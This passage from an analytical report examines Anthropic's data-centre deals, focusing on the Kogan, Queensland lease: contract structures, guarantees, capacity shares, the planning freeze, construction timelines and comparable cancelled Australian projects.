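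The site most like Kogan may be in Louisiana, where another bitcoin miner, Hut 8, began work in October on a 330 MW campus that it hopes to expand to a gigawatt. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* that the computers should start running in the second quarter of 2027.

Dashes in the table mark details that these accounts do not give.

| Place | Partner | Megawatts | Value (US$ billion) | Start | Building owner | Chip supplier | Payment guarantor | Status |
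|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various | Amazon | Up to 5,000 | At least 110.0 | May 2026 | Amazon or its landlords | Amazon | – | Signed |
| Various | Google | – | At least 121.3 | April 2026 | Google or its landlords | Google | – | Signed |
| – | Google and Broadcom | About 3,500 | – | 2027 | – | Broadcom (Google TPUs) | – | Signed |
| Various | Microsoft | – | At least 44.9 | November 2026 | Microsoft or its suppliers | Microsoft or its suppliers | – | Signed |
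| SpaceX's computing sites | SpaceX | – | Up to 120.5 | 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX (Nvidia chips) | – | Signed |
| West Virginia | Nscale | 460 | 44.6 | – | Nscale | Nscale (inferred) | – | Reported as signed |
| – | Nscale, second deal | – | About 45 | – | – | – | – | In talks |
| Kentucky | TeraWulf | About 401 | 19 | 2027–2028 | TeraWulf | – | Google | Signed |
| Louisiana | Hut 8 and Fluidstack | 330 | – | Second quarter of 2027 | Hut 8 | Anthropic (Google TPUs) | – | Under construction |
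| United States at first | Theseus Infrastructure | – | – | – | Theseus | – | – | Partnership announced |
| Edmonton | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | In talks |
| Kogan, Queensland | Zerra DC | 360 if one building | – | From 2027 | Zerra and its partners (inferred) | – | – | Signed, with conditions |

Macquarie announced the Theseus venture in August. Singapore's sovereign investor GIC and funds run by Macquarie's asset management arm will own it. A different arm, Macquarie Capital, backs the Kogan campus. Their shared parent may have helped Zerra and Anthropic find each other, but there is no public evidence that it did.

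The rows can't be added together because some give a minimum and others a maximum, and the chips Anthropic gets from Google and Broadcom may go into buildings listed in other rows. The list is also incomplete. Parekh mentions a $9 billion deal with Riot Platforms and talks with Stream Data Centers over up to a gigawatt, and 李's article links to reports of agreements with Lambda for $35 billion and Rum Group for $13.7 billion.

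### Renting from a cloud or leasing a building

The Nscale and TeraWulf deals cover similar amounts of power, but Nscale's price works out at about $16 million per megawatt per year, compared with about $2.4 million for TeraWulf's. The main reason is that Nscale's price should include the chips, which cost far more than the building. A cloud price also normally includes electricity, which the tenant of a building usually pays for separately.

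In a cloud contract, the provider secures the building and power, buys the chips, and repairs or replaces them when they fail. Anthropic sends its work over the network. The provider takes most of the construction risk, and Anthropic may not have to pay if the provider is late. Sean reports that Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

Anthropic still carries the risk that it won't need the capacity. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it must pay the difference (a "true-up") if its spending falls short of the minimum. It also depends on a rival to deliver on time.

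If Anthropic leases a building instead, it gets more control and, it expects, lower costs over time. It can also choose its chips later. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). But Anthropic has to fill the building once it is ready, and if the chips arrive late, it could be paying rent on an empty building.

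The other big risk is the length of the commitment. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and building arrangements last 20 years, with payments that rise annually. Chips may be out of date after five years, so Anthropic would need to replace those in such a building several times. Some of these contracts also pass on the full cost of gas, with no cap. The terms at Kogan are private, but Zerra has not ruled out building a gas plant, and a similar clause could become expensive if it did.

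Anthropic has also publicly promised to cover any increase its data centres cause in consumers' electricity prices, including the cost of grid infrastructure. The Macquarie announcement repeats the promise on prices for the Theseus sites. Reports on Kogan mention only Zerra's promise to pay for the grid connection. If Anthropic's promise also applied to Kogan, it would address one of the objectors' main complaints better than anything the developer has offered.

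Under either kind of contract, Anthropic has to keep selling its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is committed for years while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a growth forecast it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That leaves some room for slower growth than expected, but only if the forecast is sound.

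### Why Google stands behind the Kentucky lease

TeraWulf needs to borrow against 20 years of rent from Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. With the backstop, lenders can also rely on Google, one of the richest companies in the world, if Anthropic stops paying. The developer can then usually borrow more, or at a lower rate.

Google has its own reasons to help. It owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so new buildings for Anthropic can also increase Google's sales. Google pays nothing under its promise unless Anthropic defaults, but then it could owe years of rent on a building in Kentucky.

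Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, has given similar support. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it.

No backstop has been reported at Kogan. Voltgrid News reports that the tenant there is Anthropic's Australian subsidiary, so a guarantee from the parent company or someone else matters more. In tender documents leaked in July, Anthropic acknowledged that credit agencies did not rate it investment grade and asked bidders how they would raise the money anyway, according to w.media.

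Anthropic's finances have improved since then. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, before the money from its share sale. That would easily cover the rent on one building, but it also has to support $900.9 billion of other commitments. Lenders to Zerra would probably still want a guarantee, and Google might have less reason to offer one if the building held another company's chips.

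### Queensland's share of the total

The most useful public total comes from the technology news site The Information. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) reported on 8 September that The Information had counted 14.8 GW of deals Anthropic signed in 11 months, on top of 1 GW to 2 GW it had reserved earlier. Anthropic signed the Queensland lease eight days after that report, so the table below adds Kogan to each total.

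Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that only 5.9 GW to 9.6 GW of that capacity is tied to particular sites. This gives a second, smaller total for comparison.

| Compared with | One building (0.36 GW) | Four buildings (1.44 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 GW signed in 11 months | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| The same, plus 1–2 GW reserved earlier | 2.1–2.2% | 7.9–8.4% |
| 5.9–9.6 GW tied to particular sites | 3.6–5.8% | 13–20% |

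The right-hand column is hypothetical because Anthropic is not known to have leased the other three buildings. If "first stage" means two buildings, the figure in the top row would be 4.6 per cent.

Companies count watts differently, which is the main weakness in these calculations. The Louisiana campus draws 330 MW but has only 245 MW of usable computing, according to Parekh. Kogan's 360 MW is computing load alone, so the first building would have nearly one and a half times as much usable computing as the whole Louisiana campus. If most of the 14.8 GW is site power, a fairer comparison would use the 540 MVA planned for Kogan's first substation, which would raise Queensland's share to about 3.5 per cent.

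The share also depends on timing. Parekh cites projections that Anthropic will have 5 GW of capacity in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. If the first Kogan building opened in 2027, it would make up just under 4 per cent of that year's capacity and a smaller share in 2028.

A rough comparison by cost gives a similar result. At the Kentucky rate, a 360 MW building would cost about $17 billion to rent over 20 years, or just under 2 per cent of Anthropic's commitments. The actual rent could be quite different, and the comparison excludes the cost of the chips Anthropic would need to install there.

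Anthropic's global business does not depend on the Kogan site, but its plans for Australia may, because this is its only announced lease there. The July tender also went to several other developers, including AirTrunk, NEXTDC and CDC, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported that Anthropic might split the work between them, so it could be negotiating other Australian deals. CDC's record 555 MW contract is probably not with Anthropic, since CDC describes its unnamed customer as high-end investment grade.

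### Why Australia?

Anthropic has said it wants computing capacity in Australia mainly because it believes democracies should lead in AI and because customers have asked for it. When it announced its Sydney office, it said local capacity was "among the most consistent requests" from Australian businesses and government agencies, particularly those with data residency requirements, which are rules or policies that require an organisation to keep certain data inside the country.

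Australia and New Zealand have real demand for Claude, ranking fourth and eighth in the world for use relative to population. But Anthropic spoke of adding capacity through partners "using infrastructure already in place", which it could do in existing data centres in Sydney or Melbourne. It described longer-term infrastructure as a separate matter, still in "early conversations". Data residency is therefore a good reason to have some computers in Australia, but a much weaker reason for a 360 MW building at Kogan.

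Keeping data in Australia also does not guarantee access to the models. In June, US export controls led to a suspension that briefly cut Australian companies off from Anthropic's Mythos-tier model, according to w.media. A local data centre would not necessarily have prevented that, because Anthropic would still have been subject to US law.

A data centre as large as the one proposed at Kogan makes more sense if it also serves other countries. In its memorandum with the Australian Government, Anthropic agreed to work on infrastructure that could make Australia a "trusted regional hub". Distance matters little for most uses of a chatbot, because sending a question from Singapore or Tokyo to Queensland and back adds perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to an answer that takes several seconds to write.

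Anthropic's public statements partly support energy as a reason for its interest in Australia. In April, the company said it was exploring investments in data centres and energy there, and in the memorandum it supported more renewable power, with backup for when the wind and sun are low. According to Kanchwala, Reuters described Australia as rich in renewable energy and a lower-cost alternative to crowded markets in the United States and Asia.

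Anthropic's record elsewhere suggests that it puts getting power quickly ahead of getting clean power. Better Data Center Project estimates that gas will supply about 87 per cent of the power for Anthropic's contracted US data centres in 2028 and coal another 11 per cent. It found commitments to renewable power only in Norway and Canada. The estimate assumes that, without new renewable contracts, fossil fuel plants will meet the extra demand, so it depends partly on a judgement about how the grid will respond. Still, the large substation 600 metres from the Kogan site was probably a bigger attraction than Queensland's potential for solar power.

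The argument about land and politics comes mostly from outsiders. Olivia Shen of the USSC pointed to Australia's land, renewable energy and stable democracy. She also said it made sense for Anthropic to spread its computing beyond the United States, given uncertain regulation and local opposition to data centres there. That inference is reasonable and consistent with the talks in Edmonton. But Anthropic has since met local opposition in Queensland too, and Australia plans new limits on data centres' use of resources from 2027.

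The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic needs capacity wherever it can get it. It says in the prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs before. The Australian tender's 2027 deadline also suggests that the company is in a hurry. Land, politics and customers would then help explain why it looked in Australia, and the promise of a large power connection would explain why it accepted a site so far from any city.

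Anthropic's published reasons don't explain why it chose Kogan over another Australian site. The companies jointly praised the Western Downs after the choice, as part of the case for approval.

### Training models or serving users

The only direct evidence of the site's purpose is still the unnamed source's statement to Reuters that it was for inference. 李's version of the same report says it was "mainly" for inference, which would allow for some training.

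Kogan is well suited to inference. A very large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so companies try to keep the chips close together or connect their sites with very fast links. Inference is easier to spread across sites because each request can go to a different building. Anthropic already has software that assigns work to different chips and cloud providers, and that software could also send requests to a building in Queensland.

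Anthropic could train models at Kogan if it ran short of training capacity, unless the lease or Australian copyright law prevented it. A 360 MW building could hold enough chips for substantial training, and Parekh reports that Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on inference this year. Anthropic could also move inference to Kogan to free up chips for training in the United States.

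### Does the pretraining delay change what Anthropic needs?

On 30 November, three days after the Queensland freeze, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, when the model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making sure its models behave as intended).

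The delay is unlikely to change Anthropic's need for Kogan. If the schedule holds, pretraining will start before the Queensland freeze ends on 2 March, and well before Zerra could finish a building. A site meant for inference also would not have hosted the pretraining run.

The delay may leave Anthropic with spare chips in the short term, some of which it could use to serve customers. That relief would end long before the new buildings open in 2027. Anthropic also can't easily cut its orders in response to a six-week change. It usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

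Amodei also announced that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and this could matter more. Anthropic can keep selling the models it has already released, and a short pause would have little effect. If the pause lasted many months, however, customers might move to rivals with newer models. Demand for inference would then grow more slowly, and Anthropic might need less new capacity in 2027 and 2028.

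In September, Amodei urged AI companies to slow the pace of new capabilities, days before Anthropic signed the Kogan lease. The two are consistent if the new computers will serve more users rather than train stronger models, though revenue from those users also helps pay for the next model.

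## What the delay means for the developer and for Anthropic

The freeze hurts Zerra more than Anthropic, but it came before construction began, when a delay does the least harm. Anthropic probably owes no rent yet and gets nearly all its computing elsewhere. Both companies face a greater risk after 2 March 2027, because an appeal or a refusal could delay the project far longer than the freeze.

### What Zerra can do while it waits

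Zerra can't construct the first building, its substation or the workers' village until it has planning approval.

It probably can't draw on construction loans either, since banks usually wait for an approval that nobody can still appeal.

Planning law doesn't stop Zerra from ordering transformers and generators now, and large transformers can take two years or more to arrive. But without loans, the partners would have to pay the deposits themselves, and they could end up with equipment for a site they can't use. Any orders Zerra has placed are private.

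During the freeze, Zerra can still finish the design, have the grid connection studied and negotiate with QGC over its gas operations. It can also sign contracts for renewable power and treated water that take effect only if the campus goes ahead. Some of this work might have lasted until March anyway. If the grid connection is the slowest step, the freeze may barely change the opening date.

Delays cost much more once construction has started, as Dexus, one of Zerra's partners, has just found. Dexus's *2026 Annual results* (2026) reports that Waterfront Brisbane, an office development, will probably not finish until late 2029. Dexus's share of the cost has risen, mainly because of interest and leasing incentives. At Kogan, the A$2.5 billion loan used earlier as an illustration would cost almost A$15 million a month in interest once Zerra had drawn all of it. For now, Zerra is presumably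 paying mostly for staff, consultants and its rights to the land.

### Is a 2027 opening still possible?

Sean reports that Anthropic hopes to start using the site in 2027. If approval comes in April or May and nobody appeals, Zerra could start building around June, which would leave about seven months.

Other developers' schedules suggest that this is too short. The property company Goodman Group broke ground on a Sydney data centre, SYD01, in early 2026, according to w.media's *Goodman breaks ground on 90MW Sydney DC* (2026). Pollock's *Goodman Group's Sydney data centre on track for 2028 opening* (2026) reports that the first of its five halls should be ready in early 2028. w.media's *CDC Data Centres plans WA’s largest AI and advanced technology campus* (2025) describes a faster plan in Perth, and w.media's *Goodman advances Los Angeles data centre push* (2026) covers a small centre in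 California. The table also includes the Louisiana campus where Anthropic is the tenant.

| Project | First part to open | Clock starts | Planned opening | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYD01, Sydney | 12.2 MW | Construction start, early 2026 | Early 2028 | About two years |
| CDC, Perth | First stage, costing A$415 million | Announcement, August 2025 | 2026 | Up to 16 months |
| Goodman and DataBank, Los Angeles | 6 MW | Land purchase, 2023 | December 2026 | At least three years |
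| Hut 8, Louisiana | Part or all of 330 MW | Start of work, October 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | 6–9 months |

These are planned timelines, measured from different starting points. Louisiana is closest to Kogan in size and by far the fastest, probably because much of the preparation came before the official start. If Kogan starts in June, its first computers would come online between December 2027 and March 2028 at Louisiana's pace, or in 2029 at SYD01's.

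A small first hall could therefore open at the very end of 2027 if everything went right, but the whole 360 MW building almost certainly could not. It would hold as much computing as about 30 halls of SYD01's size, and even the 32 MW centre in Los Angeles needs nine months to go from its first hall to full capacity.

The 2027 target was optimistic even before the freeze. Submissions closed on 11 November, so a council using its full 35 business days would have decided in early January at the earliest. With the freeze, meeting the target depends on almost nothing going wrong.

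An appeal would end any chance of meeting the 2027 date. The freeze could therefore save Zerra time if it leads to a call-in, because a call-in would rule out an ordinary appeal.

### What Dexus and Macquarie have told investors

Dexus has disclosed very little about its financial exposure. In its August results, it described its stake in Australian Data Centres as "a modest investment" and did not give an amount. It also said Australian Data Centres' planned projects could offer growth opportunities, including partnerships with outside investors.

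According to the same results, which list two office towers but not the Western Downs, Dexus's committed spending on its development pipeline is about A$490 million for the year to June 2027. If lenders provided A$2.5 billion of a A$3.6 billion first building, the partners would have to find the other A$1.1 billion, more than twice that annual commitment. Dexus had A$2.5 billion in cash and undrawn loans, so it could afford a share, but it presumably wants other investors in the project too.

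The delay makes that money harder to raise. An outside investor would probably wait for the planning decision, or ask for better terms to commit sooner. Dexus would bear any loss on its stake directly, because it holds Australian Data Centres on its own balance sheet rather than in a fund, according to New Project Media's *Dexus-backed data centre platform seeks capital partners*. The platform has other projects to offer investors in the meantime, including two planned at 200 MW each.

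Dexus told investors about the campus on the day of the lease announcement. Its latest release in the public coverage, the *September 2026 quarter update* (2026), came out on 28 October, a month before the freeze. Australian listing rules require a company to promptly announce any news likely to materially affect its share price. A pause on a "modest" investment may not meet that threshold.

None of the coverage of the campus includes a figure from Macquarie Capital. AAP and Constantin quote neither Macquarie nor Dexus in their reports on the freeze, so investors in both companies have little information.

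### Estimating the rent that Zerra won't collect yet

No source gives the rent at Kogan. The best published comparison is Anthropic's lease in Kentucky. Applying its rate to one 360 MW building gives a rough estimate:

1. US$19 billion divided by 401 MW and 20 years is about US$2.37 million per megawatt per year.
2. For 360 MW, that is about US$853 million a year, or US$71 million a month.
3. At 69 US cents to the Australian dollar, the deferred rent is **about A$100 million a month**.

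The estimate is probably too high because it averages rent over 20 years, and rents in long leases usually start lower and rise. If the rent rose 3 per cent a year, it would be about A$77 million a month in the first year.

Australian returns suggest an even lower figure. Goodman Group (2026) expects a yield on cost of 8.0 per cent from its current developments, almost three-quarters of which are data centres. Yield on cost is roughly a year's rent divided by the cost of the project. At 8 per cent, a A$3.6 billion building would bring in only A$24 million a month in rent. If the building really costs A$8 billion, its share of the headline figure, the rent would be A$53 million a month.

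At the Kentucky rate, by contrast, Zerra would earn back the A$3.6 billion in about three years, which is implausibly fast. Either rents in Australia are much lower or the application's construction cost leaves out a lot. On this evidence, a rent of A$25 million to A$100 million a month is reasonable.

Most of this rent is deferred rather than lost. If Anthropic's lease runs for a fixed number of years from handover, Zerra still collects every payment, but later, and it also spends the construction money later. The freeze therefore costs Zerra much less than three months' rent, unless building costs rise quickly or the lease has a fixed end date.

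### What Anthropic stands to lose

If the whole building were ready in 2027, it would supply just under 4 per cent of the capacity that forecasters expect Anthropic to have that year. The whole building was unlikely to be ready by then, so the share would probably be much smaller. Anthropic is short of computing capacity, so even a small delay could limit what it sells, but it can serve users from other sites in the meantime.

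Anthropic is unlikely to owe rent before handover, judging by how such leases usually work. A tenant in a hurry sometimes agrees to reimburse a developer for early design work or equipment, and Zerra may have asked for a deposit or bank guarantee. Apart from any such commitments, Anthropic has probably spent money mainly on lawyers and engineers.

The delay shouldn't put Anthropic's chips at risk either. The company plans to buy most of them after it has secured the building, and if it has already ordered some for Kogan, it could install them elsewhere.

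The effect on **Anthropic's standing in Australia** may be the most serious of the four. In April, Anthropic called Australia a "natural partner", The Standard reported. The premier announced the lease five months later, which gave him a personal stake in the project. A delay doesn't breach Anthropic's memorandum with the federal government, and both governments can still say they want the company's investment.

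Anthropic has a harder problem with residents. Zerra controls most of the campus's response to their objections, but Anthropic is better known, so it gets the headlines. Reuters said the submissions set up a "showdown" between Anthropic and the community, and the title of Whiteman's October report from Dalby refers to "a deep well of distrust". By responding to the freeze jointly with Zerra, Anthropic tied its reputation to decisions it may not control, such as whether to build a gas plant.

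If the minister called in the project and removed residents' right to appeal, an approval could damage Anthropic's standing with them more than the delay does. Anthropic could reduce that risk by publishing its own commitments on power prices and water before the decision.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq at US$83 a share on 19 November, eight days before the freeze. US rules require a listed company to file a notice within four business days of certain events, such as ending a major contract made outside its ordinary business, and to describe material risks in its regular reports. They don't require it to announce every setback immediately.

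An order to a Queensland council isn't obviously one of those events. The Kogan rent would also be less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's total commitments, even at the Kentucky rate, so the company could reasonably decide that the freeze was not material. It must still avoid misleading investors, so it would have to be careful about repeating any forecast it had given them that included Kogan in 2027.

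If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first annual report will probably be due by the end of March, about four weeks after the freeze ends. That report would be a natural place to describe the lease, although Anthropic might include it only in a total.

### If approval comes soon after the freeze

Zerra would benefit most from this outcome. It could complete its loans, order the remaining equipment and start work around the middle of 2027. Anthropic would get its first capacity in 2028 or 2029, depending on which of the schedules above proved more accurate.

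Neither side would have much reason to leave the deal, but one of them might be able to. If the parties set the lease's deadline when they still expected the data centre to open in 2027, the deadline could pass before the conditions are met. They would then have to agree on an extension, and whichever side needed the deal less could ask for something in return. Anthropic might want lower rent or an option on the next building.

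Zerra's bargaining position would depend on demand from other tenants, which looks strong. Allens treats CDC's record 555 MW contract as a sign of the market's scale, and the contract shows that at least one other customer wants very large blocks of capacity. NEXTDC spent A$397 million more in the past financial year than the top of its forecast range, partly because it sped up construction to meet customers' delivery dates. Sean cites official figures showing that Australian investment in communications and media equipment almost tripled in the September quarter. With planning approval, Zerra could probably replace Anthropic, though perhaps not quickly.

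### If approval comes with expensive conditions

If the conditions added A$500 million to the cost of the first building (a figure invented for illustration), Zerra would need another A$40 million a year in rent to earn 8 per cent on that money. That is between 3 and 14 per cent of the annual rent implied by the estimates above.

Anthropic could probably absorb the increase. At the price it pays Nscale, which should include chips, 360 MW of computing would cost about US$5.8 billion a year. An extra A$40 million (about US$28 million) is roughly 0.5 per cent of that. A company short of computing would usually rather pay the extra amount than wait another year.

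However, if the lease fixes the rent, Zerra and its investors would bear the extra cost rather than Anthropic. Developers often make such agreements conditional on getting an approval they find acceptable, so Zerra might be able to withdraw or renegotiate the price. Anthropic could have a similar right if the approval conditions reduced its power supply or delayed handover too much.

Conditions on the later buildings would give the two companies different interests. If the state approved one building and made the other three wait for proof of power and water, Anthropic might lose nothing, unless it has an option on those three. Zerra would have to pay for the roads, grid connection and other shared works with only a quarter of the planned campus approved. The partners could still go ahead, but investors who had based their valuation on 1.44 GW would want to pay less for their share.

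A requirement to bring new renewable generation could affect the project's schedule more than its budget. Zerra might sign contracts quickly, but wind and solar farms also need approvals, and wind farms have had particular trouble getting them in Queensland. If the data centre couldn't open until the farms did, Anthropic might have to wait for several projects it doesn't control.

### If the campus is refused or delayed for years

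The companies differ most in their ability to replace the Kogan site. Anthropic could find another site, but Zerra could not. Zerra could find another tenant, but that would not help because the obstacle would be the planning decision.

Zerra and its partners would lose most of what they had spent on design and studies, plus any deposits they couldn't recover. They would keep whatever rights they have to the land, which would still be next to a major substation, and could try again with a smaller campus. Dexus's description of its stake suggests it could take the loss. The loss would be worse for Zerra, since the campus is larger than all the capacity Zerra's owner says it has secured elsewhere.

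Anthropic could probably leave once the deadline in its lease passed, and perhaps as soon as a refusal became final. It might also keep the same partners and move to Zerra's Melbourne site, or to Australian Data Centres' two 200 MW projects, which together would have more capacity than the first building at Kogan.

CDC and NEXTDC are other possible hosts, since Anthropic reportedly sent its July tender to both. Infratil, which owns part of CDC, describes CDC as the only major operator in the region with the top-level "Certified Strategic" status at all its facilities. That could appeal to Anthropic if it wants more government customers. But CDC has already promised 555 MW to another customer, and as of August, NEXTDC still had 565 MW of orders to deliver.

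A single replacement site in Sydney would be hard to find. w.media's *Goodman wins approval for 135MW Macquarie Park data centre* (2026) describes an approved centre in Sydney. Anthropic would need nearly three centres of that size, or about six the size of SYD01, to match one Kogan building. SYD01's 61 MW of computing still had no announced customer in May. Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney* (2026) attributes a wider move away from the city to government policy and limits on power.

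Sean argues that while the council's decision is pending, money goes to data centres that already have approval. This should hold for Anthropic too. The longer Queensland takes, the more likely Anthropic is to use small Australian sites or a large one overseas instead. It could still open at Kogan later, but it would need the building less and could bargain harder over the terms.

### What happened to Goodman's Project Mars

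On 28 September, 12 days after Anthropic's lease was announced, Goodman dropped plans for Project Mars, a A$1.2 billion data centre in Lane Cove West, in northern Sydney. The Weekly Times' *Developer Goodman cans proposed Lane Cove West data centre* (2026) reports that Goodman had told the state planning department it would not proceed.

The reasons for scrapping Project Mars are disputed. One News Page's *Sydney's $1.2bn Project Mars data centre plan scrapped* (2026) reports that Goodman blamed changes in policy and regulation. Information Age's *Controversial Sydney data centre plan scrapped* (2026) says the company relented after a community backlash. Kreber (2026), in *Otpor građana u Australiji zaustavio gradnju podatkovnog centra*, gives both reasons, which are hard to separate because public opposition can lead governments to change the rules. Kogan also faces both public opposition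 and changes in policy and regulation.

The projects are otherwise quite different. Project Mars would have stood metres from people's homes, according to Reuters' *Australian developer axes Sydney suburban data centre plan after local opposition* (2026). Objections about noise and appearance should carry less weight on Kogan's industrial land, but objections about electricity should carry more, because Project Mars was smaller, at 90 MW.

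Goodman could also drop Project Mars without serious harm to its business. It had A$14.5 billion of developments under way in March, and it had won approval for the 135 MW Macquarie Park centre less than four weeks before it dropped the project. It usually starts building data centres before customers sign, so it can cancel a plan without necessarily breaking a promise to a tenant. Zerra has a signed tenant and far fewer alternatives, so it has much more reason to continue.

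Other cancelled projects were also close to homes or towns. Information Age's *Community backlash kills WA data centre* reports that GreenSquare's A$1.1 billion proposal in Perth drew nearly 1,900 submissions, most of them opposed. Kogan received a third as many. GreenSquare failed to win people over even though it had forecast 180 permanent jobs, more per dollar of investment than Zerra forecasts at Kogan.

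In the Blue Mountains, west of Sydney, a construction company withdrew plans for a A$4.8 million data centre after residents objected to constant low-frequency noise. ESD News' *Blue Mountains residents score win against data centre* quotes the local mayor praising the "mature reflection from the applicant". The project would have cost about as much as half a megawatt of capacity at the Kogan campus, so being small does not protect a project from local opposition.

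Goodman and the Blue Mountains company both withdrew their plans, which shows that opposition can stop an Australian data centre without a formal refusal. But these cases are a poor guide to the odds at Kogan, because cancelled projects attract more attention than approved ones, and Goodman itself had one project cancelled and another approved in September. At Kogan, the state stepped in while the developer still wanted to build, so Zerra could lose the project even if it does everything it can to keep it.
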